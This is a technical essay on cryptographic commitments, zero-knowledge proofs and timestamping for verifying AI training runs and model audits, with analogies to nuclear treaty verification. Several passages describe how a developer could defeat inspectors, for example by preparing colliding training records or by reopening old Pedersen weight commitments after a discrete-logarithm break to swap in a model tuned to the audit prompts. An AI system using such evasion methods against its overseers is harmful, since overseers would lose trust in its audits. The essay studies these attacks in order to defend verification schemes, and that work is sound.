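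For round trips, that would mean a short conversation could convince a verifier that a map has no round trip, and nobody expects this to be possible for every such map. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos showed that if it were, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. The hierarchy sorts problems by how many times they alternate between "there is" and "for every". "There is a round trip" is on the first level, and "there is a move such that every reply loses" is on the second. A collapse would mean that further alternations never make a problem harder. Nobody has ruled out a collapse, but it would astonish most complexity theorists.

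Computational zero-knowledge proofs avoid the problem because their commitments are encrypted. An unlimited reader can work out the simulator's coin toss from the locked boxes even when the claim is true, so naming the coin toss proves nothing. Arguments also avoid it, because Fortnow's reasoning applies only if soundness holds against an unlimited prover. A model's score on a set of prompts comes from a long general-purpose calculation that lacks the special structure of the two maps. A developer who wants permanent secrecy for a claim about that score therefore has to offer an argument, and the inspector has to accept one.

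In principle, the inspector doesn't have to accept a stronger assumption in exchange. Any one-way function is enough for permanently hiding commitments, and Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues (2007) note in *Statistically Hiding Commitments and Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments from Any One-Way Function* that permanently binding commitments need such a function too. The amount of data can also be modest. In 1996 Damgård and colleagues estimated that a statistical zero-knowledge argument about a circuit of 10,000 logic gates would take about 3 megabytes, with a cheating probability of 2⁻⁵⁰.

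An argument doesn't have to rely on a single hard problem either. Brassard and colleagues suggest running the protocol twice with different masked commitments, one based on factoring and the other on discrete logarithms, so that a cheat would have to solve both problems in time. That would be a poor pair today, because Shor's algorithm solves both. Repeating the protocol with encrypted commitments would weaken secrecy, since a reader could attack whichever problem turned out to be easier. For encrypted commitments, they suggest splitting each bit into two random bits that add up to it and committing to each half with a different scheme.

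### Setups with a switch

In 2006 Jens Groth, Rafail Ostrovsky and Amit Sahai built non-interactive proofs around public numbers that have two settings. One setting gives perfect soundness and computational zero knowledge, while the other gives perfect zero knowledge and computational soundness. An ordinary computer can't tell the two settings apart.

A simple commitment with such a switch needs two more public numbers, *u* and *v*, besides *g* = 2 and *h* = 13. The prover sends the pair (gʳuᵐ, hʳvᵐ). In the hiding setting, *u* and *v* are *g* and *h* raised to the same power, such as *u* = 2² = 4 and *v* = 13² = 8. Committing to *m* = 3 with *r* = 4 then gives the same pair, (12, 16), as committing to *m* = 8 with *r* = 5. In the binding setting, *v* is some other number, say 16, and committing to *m* = 3 with *r* = 4 gives (12, 13). To open this to *m* = 8, the prover would still need *r*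 = 5 to get the 12, but the second number would then be 2 instead of 13.

The switch doesn't escape the limit, because each setting makes only one property permanent. On the hiding setting, anyone who knows that the power was 2 can open a commitment to any value, so the prover must not create the numbers. If the inspector creates them, it could supply the binding setting instead, and the developer wouldn't notice until somebody read its secrets years later. The developer should insist on a proof that *u* and *v* are the same power. Drawing the numbers from a public source of randomness wouldn't help, because only one value of *v* gives the hiding setting for any given *u*, and at realistic sizes a random draw would almost never produce it.

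### Ways round the limit

The impossibility proof assumes that there are only two parties and that they exchange only ordinary messages. Dropping one of those assumptions can make both properties permanent, but the parties must then trust something else.

A commitment can be both permanently secret and permanently binding if a trusted third party helps set it up. In Ron Rivest's 1999 scheme, a dealer privately gives the prover two random numbers *a* and *b*, and gives the verifier a random *x* together with y = ax + b, all modulo a large prime *p*. The prover commits to *m* by sending m + a. To open the commitment, the prover reveals *a* and *b*, and the verifier checks them against *x* and *y*. The hiding is perfect because the verifier's *x* and *y* are consistent with every possible *a*. To open the commitment to a different value, the prover would have to change *a* and *b* so that they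 still satisfy the verifier's equation, which requires guessing *x* and has a one in *p* chance of success. But if the dealer keeps a record of *a*, anyone who obtains it can read the commitment at any time.

Several parties can share that trust. Brassard and colleagues cite commitments that no amount of computing power can break as long as more than two-thirds of the participants are honest and each pair has a private channel. With seven participants, two could be dishonest. Sometimes an honest majority is enough. For secrecy, enough participants must stay honest for as long as the secret matters, because a group larger than the scheme tolerates could later pool its records and recover the secret.

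Another possibility is to use a channel that loses each bit with probability one half, without the sender learning which bits arrived. To commit to a bit, Brassard and colleagues have the prover fill a grid with random 0s and 1s so that the number of 1s in every row is odd if the bit is 1 and even if it is 0, and then send the whole grid over the channel. The verifier learns the bit only if some row arrives complete. To cheat at the opening, the prover has to lie about an entry in every row and hope that none of those entries arrived. With 50 rows of 60 entries, the verifier's chance of learning the bit early is about 2⁻⁵⁴ and the prover's chance of cheating successfully is 2⁻⁵⁰, but each committed bit requires sending 3,000 bits. The security also depends on the physics of the channel, because a verifier with a better receiver than the prover expected would get more than half of the entries.

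Quantum communication once seemed to offer a cleaner solution. In 1988 Brassard and colleagues thought that cheating in a quantum commitment would require technology far beyond what was foreseeable. Bartusek and Khurana review the later results in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022). In 1997 Dominic Mayers, and separately Hoi-Kwong Lo and Hoi Fung Chau, proved that no quantum commitment can be both statistically hiding and statistically binding. In 2013 Dominique Unruh showed that, without trusted hardware or similar help, most natural two-party tasks can't have everlasting security against both sides, even if both have limited computing power while the protocol runs.

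Bartusek and Khurana get part of the way by letting the verifier prove that it has destroyed what it received. A qubit can carry a bit in either of two ways. Reading it in the way the sender wrote it returns the bit, and reading it in the other way returns a random result and destroys the original. Their commitment to a bit *b* works roughly like this:

1. The prover writes a random string into a row of qubits, choosing the first or second way at random for each, and sends them.
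2. It adds up the bits written in the first way, uses the result (odd or even) to mask *b*, and sends a permanently binding commitment to the masked bit and the list of choices.
3. To delete, the verifier reads every qubit in the second way and reports the results. The prover checks the ones it wrote in that way.

Suppose the string is 1011 and the prover wrote the first and third bits in the first way. Those bits are both 1, so the mask is 0, and the verifier's report must show 0 and 1 in the second and fourth places. Because the verifier doesn't know which places will be checked, with a long enough row it can pass only by reading nearly all the qubits in the second way, which destroys the mask. If it later breaks the ordinary commitment, it gets the list of choices and a masked bit that it can no longer unmask.

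The commitment is permanently binding but only computationally hiding until the verifier deletes its data. Deletion makes the hiding permanent, but the verifier can then no longer check an opening. This is acceptable in a zero-knowledge proof, where many commitments are never opened. In this way, Bartusek and Khurana obtain proofs that are sound against every prover and become statistically zero-knowledge after the deletion. They also construct more general two-party protocols in which the permanent protection starts with one party and moves to the other after the protocol ends, if the first party agrees to delete its data.

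The verifier can refuse to delete. *Certified Everlasting Functional Encryption* (Hiroka, Morimae and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges this and suggests penalising anyone who doesn't produce a valid certificate, but a rival state would be hard to penalise. The paper also explains that the idea can't work with ordinary data, because the verifier could copy it before deleting it. The verifier has to delete the qubits before anyone breaks the ordinary commitment, and it has to keep them intact until it deletes them if it may still need to check an opening. The construction commits to each bit separately, so at 128 qubits per bit, committing to a billion 16-bit weights would take about two trillion qubits.

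## Commitments opened after a break

A developer who wants its weights to stay secret for good has to use commitments whose binding could one day fail. A break does no harm if everybody has finished with the commitments by then. But people often commit to something because they intend to open it later or prove something further about its contents. If they do so after the break, premise S2 fails, even if the commitment was sent long before. Binding has to hold until the last opening or proof about the contents, so the last reliance date can fall years after the first check.

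### Which breaks reopen an old commitment

A developer can make an honest Pedersen commitment in 2027 and, if it can compute discrete logarithms by 2035, open it then to whichever value suits it best. It doesn't need to prepare for this when it makes the commitment.

Commitments made with a hash function last better, because breaking them usually takes a harder attack. In a collision attack, the attacker looks for any two messages with the same digest, whereas a second-preimage attack requires finding a message that matches the digest of one already fixed. For a 256-bit digest, trying messages at random takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find a collision and about 2²⁵⁶ to find a second preimage. If a developer sends a digest honestly in 2027 and somebody discovers a collision attack in 2030, the developer still can't open that digest to a different message, because that would take a second preimage.

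But if the developer already had the collision attack in 2027, it could have prepared two messages with the same digest, sent the digest, and chosen later which message to reveal. For a hash commitment, collisions must therefore be infeasible to find until the committer sends the digest, and second preimages must be infeasible to find until the last opening.

| Commitment | What a cheat needs in order to open it differently | How long this must stay out of reach |
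|---|---|---|
| Pedersen | A discrete logarithm | Until the last opening |
| Hash, made honestly | A second preimage | Until the last opening |
| Hash, made from a prepared pair | A collision | Until the committer sends the digest |
| Encrypted | Nothing would work | Not applicable |

Of the two kinds of permanently hiding commitment, the hash-based commitments of Halevi and Micali are likely to stay binding for longer than Pedersen's, with practically the same secrecy. A quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could break the binding of Pedersen's scheme. Shor's algorithm doesn't apply to hash functions, and the best general quantum search would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a second preimage of a 256-bit digest.

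### A prediction with twelve answers

In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) announced that they had correctly predicted the result a year early with a Sony PlayStation 3. They published only a digest of the document that named the winner, so as not to influence voters, and promised to release the document after the election. They made the digest with MD5, a hash function then still widely used.

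Further down the same page, they explained that they had made twelve PDF files with the published digest, each naming a different winner, including Barack Obama, John McCain, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey. Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues had shown in 2004 how to find MD5 collisions, but only between messages that looked like random characters. Stevens and colleagues could start from any two documents and add random-looking data, hidden in an image object, until the digests matched. They joined the files like a knockout tournament, with one collision for each match, so twelve files took eleven collisions. Each collision took less than two days on one PlayStation and one ordinary PC.

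The researchers had prepared eight files, and added four more when the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize was announced. Al Gore, who shared the prize, is among the twelve names. Adding files changes the common digest, so they could do this only before publishing it. Adding a thirteenth name afterwards would have required a second preimage. They accepted the small risk that somebody not on their list would win. If they had used a Pedersen commitment and known how to compute discrete logarithms, they could have opened it to any name without preparing a list.

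A developer with a collision attack could likewise prepare two training records with the same digest, one of the run it carried out and one cleaner, then hand over the digest and decide later which record to show. The extra data needed to make the digests match could go in the last digits of the billions of model weights, where nobody expects a pattern. Stevens and colleagues wrote that nobody could tell from one of their files alone that eleven others shared its digest. Stevens later developed a way to detect the traces that known collision attacks leave in a single file, but it is little help against an attack nobody else knows about.

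### Training records that inspectors open later

Delayed openings are central to one of the main proposals for checking AI training. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) set out the original design, which works as follows:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the firmware on a chip pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the developer's storage. It records a hash of the copy where the developer can't alter it.
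2. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the settings, the data in order and a series of intermediate checkpoints. It gives the inspector hashes of all these.
3. The inspector picks chips at random, examines them physically, reads the logged hashes and chooses which stretches of training to check.
4. The developer loads the corresponding files into an isolated cluster of computers that both sides trust. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, repeats the chosen stretches of training, and compares the outcome with the logged snapshot. It reports only whether the developer passed.

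The hashes must bind the developer until the fourth step. The inspector relies on nobody being able to find an input other than the original weights that matches the logged hash. Strictly speaking, such inputs exist, although Shavit writes that the original weights are the only match.

Collisions are a bigger danger for the hashes of training records than for those of chip snapshots. A chip takes its snapshot at a random moment and hashes it immediately, so a developer has little chance to prepare a colliding pair. The developer hashes the training records itself and can take as long as it likes. Repeating the training offers some protection, since a false record would also have to reproduce the logged weights. But a developer with two colliding versions of a data file could supply the real one when the cluster repeats the training and a clean one when the inspector samples the data for banned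 content. To catch this, the cluster would have to notice that it had received two different files with the same hash.

Shavit also suggests that the chips log a hash of the settings and training data when a run starts. The developer doesn't yet know what the weights will be when a chip takes its snapshot, so it can't work backwards from the snapshot to an innocent-looking record. This gives the inspector more evidence but extends the binding period by the length of the run.

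In Shavit's examples, inspectors aim to catch a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. If they finish with the records then, the binding has to last only a few months. Storage is another reason to inspect early, because each checkpoint can take terabytes and the developer has to keep them all until the inspection. But Shavit also sees an advantage in making developers hand over their hashes without knowing which tests inspectors will use, and researchers may find better tests later. An inspector who wants to apply the tests of 2035 to the records of 2027 needs the hash function to resist second preimages until 2035.

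### One weight commitment and five audits

In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, the developer commits to a checkpoint once and can reuse that commitment in every later audit. For each calculation, the developer makes fresh commitments only to the intermediate results. Reusing the checkpoint commitment saves a lot of work, since committing to the weights takes longer than proving a score. But the commitments are Pedersen commitments, so their binding depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute.

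Suppose the developer commits to its checkpoint on 1 June 2027, and the inspector audits it on 14 June in 2027, 2029, 2031, 2033 and 2035, with new prompts each time. The developer becomes able to compute discrete logarithms on 1 March 2034. The first four verdicts stand because the developer couldn't have opened its commitment to other weights on those four dates.

The fifth audit is worthless because, once the developer has received the prompts in June 2035, it can tune a different model to do well on them and then prove that model's score under the commitment from 2027. The protocol arranges the weights in tables and commits to each row with its own random number, so the developer only has to work out a new random number for each row to make the new weights match the old commitment. The commitment itself stays the same, so it doesn't reveal the switch.

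To replace every weight, the developer would need one discrete logarithm for each column, or about 4,000 for a table of 16 million weights. At ten minutes each, that would take a month. But the public numbers behind the columns never change, so the developer can start as soon as it has a suitable machine, and each logarithm lets it change the weights in another column. It might not need all of them, since changing some of the weights may be enough to raise the score.

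By 2035 the inspector may know about the break and insist on a proof system that doesn't depend on discrete logarithms. This would repair the proof but not the old commitment. If the developer also makes a new commitment in June 2035, before seeing the prompts, that commitment will bind it to whatever file it chooses then. The inspector learns that some model passes, but not that it is the model from the earlier audits. This may be enough for a rule about the model currently in use, as long as the inspector has another way to check which file is running. It isn't enough if the agreement requires the developer to keep using the model the inspector approved in 2027.

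### A nuclear declaration opened site by site

Arms-control researchers have proposed commitments that would stay closed for even longer. In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) looked for a way to get early declarations from states reluctant to reveal their arsenals. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) applied the idea to North Korea. The United States wants a complete list of nuclear sites at the outset, but North Korea sees such a list as a set of targets.

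Under the scheme, North Korea would divide its map into 151,200 grid points, roughly a mile apart, and commit separately to what is at each one. Nearly all the points would be recorded as empty, since outside experts expect it to declare about 100 to 200 sites. It would then hash the commitments together in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and so on through 18 levels until one digest remained. Its diplomats could bring that digest to the talks on a piece of paper. To open one site later, North Korea would reveal the site's entry and the 18 neighbouring digests needed to recalculate the top one. At 256 bits each, those digests take up less than 600 bytes in total, and they reveal nothing about the other sites.

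The commitment also helps inspectors look for undeclared sites. If the United States suspects activity somewhere, it names the coordinates, and North Korea has to show whether it declared a site there. With a second-preimage attack, North Korea could turn an empty entry into a declared site when challenged, or lower the number of warheads in an entry before inspectors arrived.

North Korea would open the entries as negotiations progressed, which could take years. Philippe and colleagues expect that it may prefer to choose the order itself and begin with sites that are already known or less sensitive. It would then open the most sensitive entries last, when the hash function has had the longest time to fail.

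Philippe and colleagues write that a new collision attack would threaten past declarations only if it also produced second preimages. This is true if the country didn't have the attack when it made the declaration. Their glossary defines collision resistance the way most cryptographers define second-preimage resistance, which makes this harder to see. They suggest that each side propose a hash function it trusts, and that the two sides combine them so that a cheat would have to defeat both. The simplest combination puts the two digests side by side, which protects binding but weakens secrecy, because either digest might leak something. They therefore point to more elaborate combinations that preserve binding if at least one of the functions provides it, and likewise secrecy.

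Each entry would also contain a random number from the inspectors, to show that the country wrote the entry after receiving the number. This would leave the country less time to prepare collisions, if the number comes before the data in everything it hashes. With 2007 equipment, Stevens and his colleagues could not have met a one-hour deadline.

More recent proposals also rely on repeated openings. In one case study in the *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, a state limits its deployed missiles and periodically lets satellites confirm that randomly selected silos are empty. The state could make a fresh declaration for each round, which would have to bind it only until the satellites had checked that round's silos. Fresh declarations would be harder to use with the "Warhead Passport" that Perry and Zhukov propose in *Cryptographic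 Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), because tracking individual warheads requires connecting new entries to old ones.

### Renewing a commitment in time

A committer can repeatedly renew the binding of a commitment before a break. Secrecy can't be renewed in a similar way. Geihs (2018) explains in *Long-Term Protection of Integrity and Confidentiality* that people who have learned a secret usually can't be made to forget it.

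One way to renew a commitment is to make a new one and prove that it holds the same value. Demirel and Lancrenon (2015), in *How to Securely Prolong the Computational Bindingness of Pedersen Commitments*, give a protocol for this. In the example of the five audits, suppose that cryptographers warn in 2033 that discrete logarithms may soon be easy at the size the developer used. The two sides then do the following:

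1. The developer commits to the same weights again, with larger numbers.
2. It proves in zero knowledge that the old and new commitments hold the same weights.
3. The inspector checks this proof before the old scheme breaks, and from then on uses only the new commitment.

If they finish renewing the commitment by 1 November 2033, the break on 1 March 2034 does no damage, because nobody relies on the old commitment by then. The new commitment has to stay binding until the last audit or the next renewal.

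Proving equality is hard because the two schemes use numbers of different sizes. In the earlier toy example, values matter only modulo 11. If the new scheme works modulo 23, then 3 and 14 are the same value in the old commitment but different values in the new one. The proof must stop a cheating developer from exploiting this. Earlier perfect zero-knowledge proofs worked only when the two ranges of values matched. Demirel and Lancrenon removed that restriction, and their protocol, however often the committer repeats it, keeps the committed value permanently secret.

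But each renewal produces another Pedersen commitment. Larger numbers help against faster ordinary computers, but they would only briefly delay a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm. The developer would need to move to a different kind of scheme, such as the one in *An Unconditionally Hiding and Long-Term Binding Post-Quantum Commitment Scheme* (Cabarcas, Demirel and colleagues, 2015). The developer would then need to prove that the old and new commitments contain the same weights, using a proof that works across two very different schemes and can handle billions of weights.

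Buldas, Geihs and Buchmann (2017), in *Long-Term Secure Commitments via Extractable-Binding Commitments*, avoid the proof of equality. In outline, the committer puts the opening of the old commitment inside the new one:

1. In 2027 the developer commits to its weights using a random number *r*, and sends the commitment C₁.
2. In 2033 it uses a new scheme to commit to the weights and *r* together, and sends C₂.
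3. In 2035 it opens C₂, which reveals the weights and *r*. The inspector checks the opening of C₂ and also checks that the weights and *r* produce C₁.

After the break, the developer can find other weights and another *r* that fit C₁. By then it has already sent C₂, but the usual definition of binding doesn't guarantee that it had chosen the contents. The definition only says that nobody can open C₂ in two different ways, so a developer could send C₂ without choosing its contents and work out a single opening after breaking C₁. A proof of security would have to show that the developer already knew the contents of C₂ in 2033. But the contents become visible only when the developer opens C₂ in 2035, and by then C₁ is no longer binding.

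Buldas and colleagues conclude that a proof based on the usual definition seems impossible, and they introduce a stronger one, extractable binding. It requires anyone who makes a valid commitment to already know its contents, meaning that an efficient program could extract them from the committer's program and random choices. The contents of C₂ could therefore already have been extracted in 2033, when C₁ was still binding, so they must be the original weights. Geihs shows how to build such commitments from hash functions that are both collision-resistant and extractable, and argues that weaker standard assumptions are unlikely to be enough. The inspector therefore has to assume more about the hash function than for an ordinary commitment.

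This method can switch to a different kind of scheme at any renewal, but the inspector learns whether the developer renewed the commitment properly only when the developer opens C₂. In an audit where the weights stay secret, the zero-knowledge proof would have to cover both layers, and every further renewal would add another layer. So far the method has mainly been applied to storage. In one of Geihs's tests, a system built on these ideas protected 12,000 files of 10 kilobytes each, about 120 megabytes in total, through a simulated century. By comparison, a billion 16-bit weights take up 2 gigabytes.

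Whichever method they use, the two sides also need public numbers for the new scheme, and the developer mustn't be able to choose them. Eilebrecht (2021), in *Composable Definitions of Long-Term Security for Commitment Schemes and their Applications*, generates them by tossing coins using the old commitments. One side commits to a random bit, the other announces its own bit, the first side opens its commitment, and the sum of the two bits decides the toss. A developer who could reopen old commitments could fix the result of every toss where it had committed first, so the tosses must also take place before the break.

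A trusted machine can replace all this mathematics. Before the break, the developer could load the checkpoint into an isolated cluster like Shavit's. The cluster would check the file against the old commitment, run the inspector's tests, and produce a new commitment to the same file under any scheme both sides accepted. This would work for very large models, but the inspector would have to trust that the cluster computes correctly, and the developer would have to trust that it has no outside connection and keeps no data afterwards. If the cluster doesn't produce a new commitment, the inspector can ask only the questions it has thought of by then.

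All these methods require the committer to help with the renewal and to still have the random numbers from the original commitment. In a cryptocurrency, many owners may not come back for years, so *Switch Commitments* (Ruffing and Malavolta, 2017) builds the remedy in from the start. Its commitments can be used like Pedersen commitments until people begin to doubt that discrete logarithms are hard to compute, after which everyone treats them as permanently binding ElGamal commitments. In a variant that Ruffing posted to the mimblewimble mailing list, the random number in each Pedersen commitment includes a hash of the matching ElGamal commitment. After the switch, the owner has to reveal the ElGamal commitment, and anyone can check the hash. A thief who could compute discrete logarithms could still find other openings, but not one that also contained the right hash.

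The documentation of Grin, a cryptocurrency designed for privacy, justifies *switch commitments* by the same asymmetry between binding and hiding, and adds that a failure of binding wouldn't affect past transactions. That is true of spent coins, but an unspent coin is a commitment its owner has yet to use, and after a break the owner could claim it was worth more. The switch prevents this but gives up secrecy, because anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can read an ElGamal commitment. That may be acceptable for a currency threatened by forged money, but a developer who revealed the ElGamal version of a commitment to its weights would disclose the weights to anyone with that ability.

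### What nobody can repair afterwards

If a break comes before the developer renews or opens a Pedersen commitment, no later work can restore its binding. Because its hiding is permanent, nobody can recover the original weights from the commitment to settle a dispute. This also harms an honest developer, who can still produce the original weights but can give the inspector no reason to believe they are the original ones. A proof made after the break that the old and new commitments are equal shows only that the new one matches whatever weights the developer has just chosen for the old one.

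Evidence from outside the commitment may still help, such as a copy of the weights that both sides sealed in 2027. The two sides could also have prepared for a break that year by having the developer make a second, hash-based commitment to the same weights. But they would have needed to establish before the break that both commitments held the same file. Otherwise the developer could have put a different model in the hash-based commitment and, after the break, opened the Pedersen commitment to match it.

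Renewal can't undo a collision that the developer prepared in advance either. A developer with two training records that have the same digest would pick one when the inspector asked for a renewal. The inspector would still gain something, because the developer would have to choose at the renewal, before seeing the inspection questions.

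## Stored proofs checked again by later readers

Even if a proof contains no secrets for anyone to recover, a later break in its soundness can make it useless as evidence to anyone who checks it again. Premise S4 assumes that people rely on the verdict the inspector reached in 2027. But a court, a state that joins the agreement later or the inspector's successor may distrust the inspector and see running the verification program on the stored proof as an easy way to settle the matter.

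Suppose that on 14 June 2027 the developer published a non-interactive proof whose soundness depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, and that they become easy to compute on 1 March 2034. A court runs the verification program on the file in 2033, and a new member state runs the same program on the same file in 2036. The program accepts both times. The court can conclude that the claim is true, but the new member learns nothing from the result, because by 2036 anyone with the right machine could have made an accepting proof of a false claim that same day. The last reliance date therefore differs between readers of the same file.

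Strict proofs are an exception. If the public numbers have the binding setting described earlier, a false claim has no accepting proof, so the new member can check the file in 2036 or a century later. It could also use the break to confirm that the numbers had that setting. But the same break would let it read the developer's secrets, so a developer who wants permanent secrecy has to instead give later readers evidence that the proof is older than the break.

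### Transcripts that convince only one inspector

The break may not matter for an interactive proof, because the transcript may never have been evidence for anyone except the original inspector. Brassard and colleagues point out that when the rounds run one after another, the verifier can produce an equally good transcript alone, using the same method as the simulator described earlier. A court that receives such a transcript can't tell whether the developer took part.

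If the developer saves time by sending the commitments for all the rounds at once, the inspector can turn the transcript into evidence for others by computing its challenges from the commitments with a one-way function, much as in a non-interactive proof. To fake a hundred rounds, the inspector would have to guess all the challenges together instead of one at a time, which takes about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. Brassard and colleagues call this a curious phenomenon. The transcript can persuade a stranger that the secret exists even though, with masked commitments, it contains no information about the secret.

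The developer can prevent this by using commitments that the inspector can open both ways, which Brassard and colleagues call chameleon. Their masked commitments based on factoring automatically have this property, because the inspector knows the square root of *s*. Those based on discrete logarithms don't, because the inspector could choose a random *e*, send s = 2 · gᵉ mod p as its supposedly random number, and reveal *e* afterwards. Faking the transcript would require the logarithm of *s*, and anyone who had that could subtract *e* to get the logarithm of 2, which presumably nobody knows. The developer can rule this out by demanding a proof at the start that the inspector knows the logarithm of *s*. After a break, anyone can compute that logarithm, so even a transcript prepared with the inspector's trick is no longer convincing.

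States may want either kind of proof. A state that lets a rival check how much computing power it used may prefer a deniable conversation, so that the rival can't prove the answer to its own allies. But deniability can hurt an honest developer, who would have nothing to show a tribunal if the inspector later said that the model had failed. An agreement with many members, or one that is expected to gain more, needs proofs that members can pass on, because the developer can't repeat the conversation with each of them. As a compromise, the inspector could sign a one-line verdict after a deniable conversation. Whether later readers believe the verdict would depend on how much they trust the inspector.

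### Showing that a proof is older than the break

The new member can rely on the 2027 proof if it knows that the proof existed before 1 March 2034. To show this, the developer can send a digest of the proof to a timestamping service, which signs the digest together with the current time. Alternatively, the developer can publish the digest somewhere widely seen, such as a newspaper.

A third way, well suited to a treaty, is to give the digest to the opposing party. The inspector's government has no reason to help the developer backdate a proof, so a digest in its files from June 2027 is strong evidence that the proof existed by then. That government might later deny receiving it, so the developer should ask for a signed receipt, or the two sides could each keep a copy of a shared register. A new member would still have to assume that the two rivals hadn't colluded.

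The digest should cover the claim, the public numbers and the verification program as well as the proof. Otherwise a developer could later substitute public numbers whose secret exponent it knows. If somebody finds a bug in the verification program, as Keegan Ryan did with the proof about quantum circuits, later readers who have the whole file can run a corrected version on the original proof instead of relying on the old verdict.

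A timestamp can't make a deniable transcript convincing to later readers, because it shows only that the transcript existed on a certain day, and the inspector could have faked it by then.

Timestamping a document can also endanger its secrecy. Braun, Buchmann and colleagues explain in *LINCOS* that standard archives send hashes of their documents to timestamping services, and that these hashes may leak information over time. Their system instead timestamps a commitment that permanently hides the document. A developer could do the same if the file includes something secret, such as a training log. The developer would have to renew the commitment's binding from time to time, but the service would never receive anything that could reveal the file if the cryptography were later broken.

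### A chain of three hash functions

Once the digest's hash function is broken, a forger can make a false proof and add meaningless data until the file matches the digest from 2027. To prevent this, the two sides can timestamp the proof again with a newer function while the old one is still secure. In this example, they publish three digests in a shared register, and a reader checks the proof on 5 October 2050.

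| Published | Function | What the digest covers | Function fails | Function must hold until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2027 | H₁ | The proof | 1 September 2033 | 10 January 2032 |
| 10 January 2032 | H₂ | The proof and the first stamp | 1 May 2041 | 1 February 2040 |
| 1 February 2040 | H₃ | The proof and both earlier stamps | 1 August 2056 | 5 October 2050 |

The reader works backwards. H₃ still holds in 2050, so the proof existed on 1 February 2040. H₂ held on that day, so nobody could have fitted a different proof to the second digest, and the proof already existed on 10 January 2032. H₁ held on that day, so by the same reasoning the proof existed on 14 June 2027. Discrete logarithms were hard to compute then, so the claim is true. The reader can conclude this even though the proof system and two of the three hash functions have failed by 2050.

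For stamps published at times t₁, …, tₙ and a check at time tₙ₊₁, Geihs gives the condition

break date of Hⱼ > tⱼ₊₁ for every j from 1 to n.

For a stored proof, the proof system's break date must also be later than t₁.

Missing a deadline doesn't always ruin the evidence. If the two sides publish the second stamp on 1 November 2033, two months after H₁ fails, the first stamp no longer shows anything, but the other two still show that the proof existed by that date, four months before anyone could have forged it. If they wait until 1 April 2034, a forger could make a false proof in March, fit it to the first digest and have it stamped in April. The chain would look complete, and only a reader who knew when H₁ failed would notice the problem.

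Each new stamp has to cover the proof itself. If the second stamp covered only the first digest, a forger in 2036 could construct a false proof with the same digest, and all the later stamps would still match.

Geihs assumes that the hash functions have a property slightly stronger than collision resistance, much like the extractable binding used for renewing commitments. Without this property, a developer might publish a digest in 2027 and only later write a document that matches it.

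### A model with breakage times

*ELSA* (Geihs and Buchmann, 2018) turns this reasoning into a security model for an archive. The attacker is a sequence of machines that grow more powerful over the years, and it can move the clock forward but not back. Each signature and commitment scheme has a breakage time, after which the attacker gets the scheme's secret parameters, such as a signing key. The attacker wins if it gets the archive's program to accept evidence for a document that nobody had signed at the claimed time.

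The program checks each timestamp as of the date of the next one, and each commitment as of the date of the next commitment. Geihs and Buchmann prove that this limits the attacker's chance of winning to at most the sum of its chances of breaking each scheme before that scheme's breakage time. Long chains therefore weaken the guarantee only slightly. For signed timestamps, Geihs calculates that an attacker with at most a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of breaking each of 65,536 timestamping services before that service's breakage time has at most a 2⁻¹¹² chance of forging a chain. The model takes the breakage times as given, so it doesn't cover a scheme that somebody secretly broke earlier.

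Their definition of secrecy gives the attacker unlimited computing power from the start, with no breakage times, and requires that the attacker still learn almost nothing about unopened files. To meet this definition, the archive uses statistically hiding commitments and splits each file among several holders, a certain number of whom are needed to reconstruct it.

Renewal takes little computation. In the simulated century described earlier, the archive renewed its commitments every ten years and its signatures every two, because certificates expire and signing keys can leak. Near the end, renewing the timestamps for all the files took 0.34 seconds, compared with 22 minutes in the system of Braun and colleagues, because a hash tree lets one timestamp cover every file. Of the two kinds of renewal, only commitment renewal requires access to the files. For a treaty, maintaining an institution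 that renews everything on time will probably be harder than the computation.

### Old signatures and old proofs

The renewal method came from work on digital signatures. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed it in 1991 for documents that must outlast the scheme used to sign them. Their first version was insecure, and they corrected it with Dave Bayer in 1993. Geihs lists several later standards and systems that use the same idea, including the Evidence Record Syntax, which lets one timestamp cover a set of documents. In each case, a reader checks whether a signature was valid at the time of its timestamp, not whether the scheme is secure today.

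Signatures have an extra weakness, because anyone who steals a person's signing key can forge their signature even while the scheme remains secure for everyone else. Archives therefore also keep old certificates and lists of revoked keys. A proof system often has no signing key to steal, but its public parameters can create a similar risk. Anyone who learned the secret exponent behind a set of Pedersen commitments could forge proofs that use them.

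Some archives replace the growing chain with a notary. The notary checks the old evidence, signs a fresh statement that it was valid, and deletes it. This keeps the file short, but later readers can't find out whether the notary checked the evidence properly.

### Certificates built on older certificates

A proof can do a notary's job by proving that an older proof passes its check. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe systems that prove each step of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and note that a developer can fold these proofs into one certificate for the whole run. A reader then checks one certificate instead of a proof for every step.

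This becomes risky when the layers come from different years. Suppose that in 2036 the developer switches to a new proof system that no one can break. It issues a certificate that it knows a proof about the original training that the 2027 program accepts, and that it has since fine-tuned the model only in permitted ways. Both claims can be true even if the original training broke the rules. Since March 2034 the developer has been able to make a 2027-style proof of anything and have it accepted, so knowing such a proof is no evidence about the training. The new system proves both claims, but a reader who treats the certificate as evidence about the original training is still relying on the old system.

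The developer can fix this by adding a requirement to the claim that the old proof match a digest the other side has held since before March 2034. With the dates in the table, the first digest can't be used in 2036 because H₁ failed in 2033. The second digest works, since the two sides published it in 2032 and H₂ holds until 2041. The new certificate needs its own stamp before H₂ fails. Alternatively, the developer could make the new certificate and have it stamped before March 2034. In either case, later readers wouldn't need to see the old proof.

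### Training records that anyone can check

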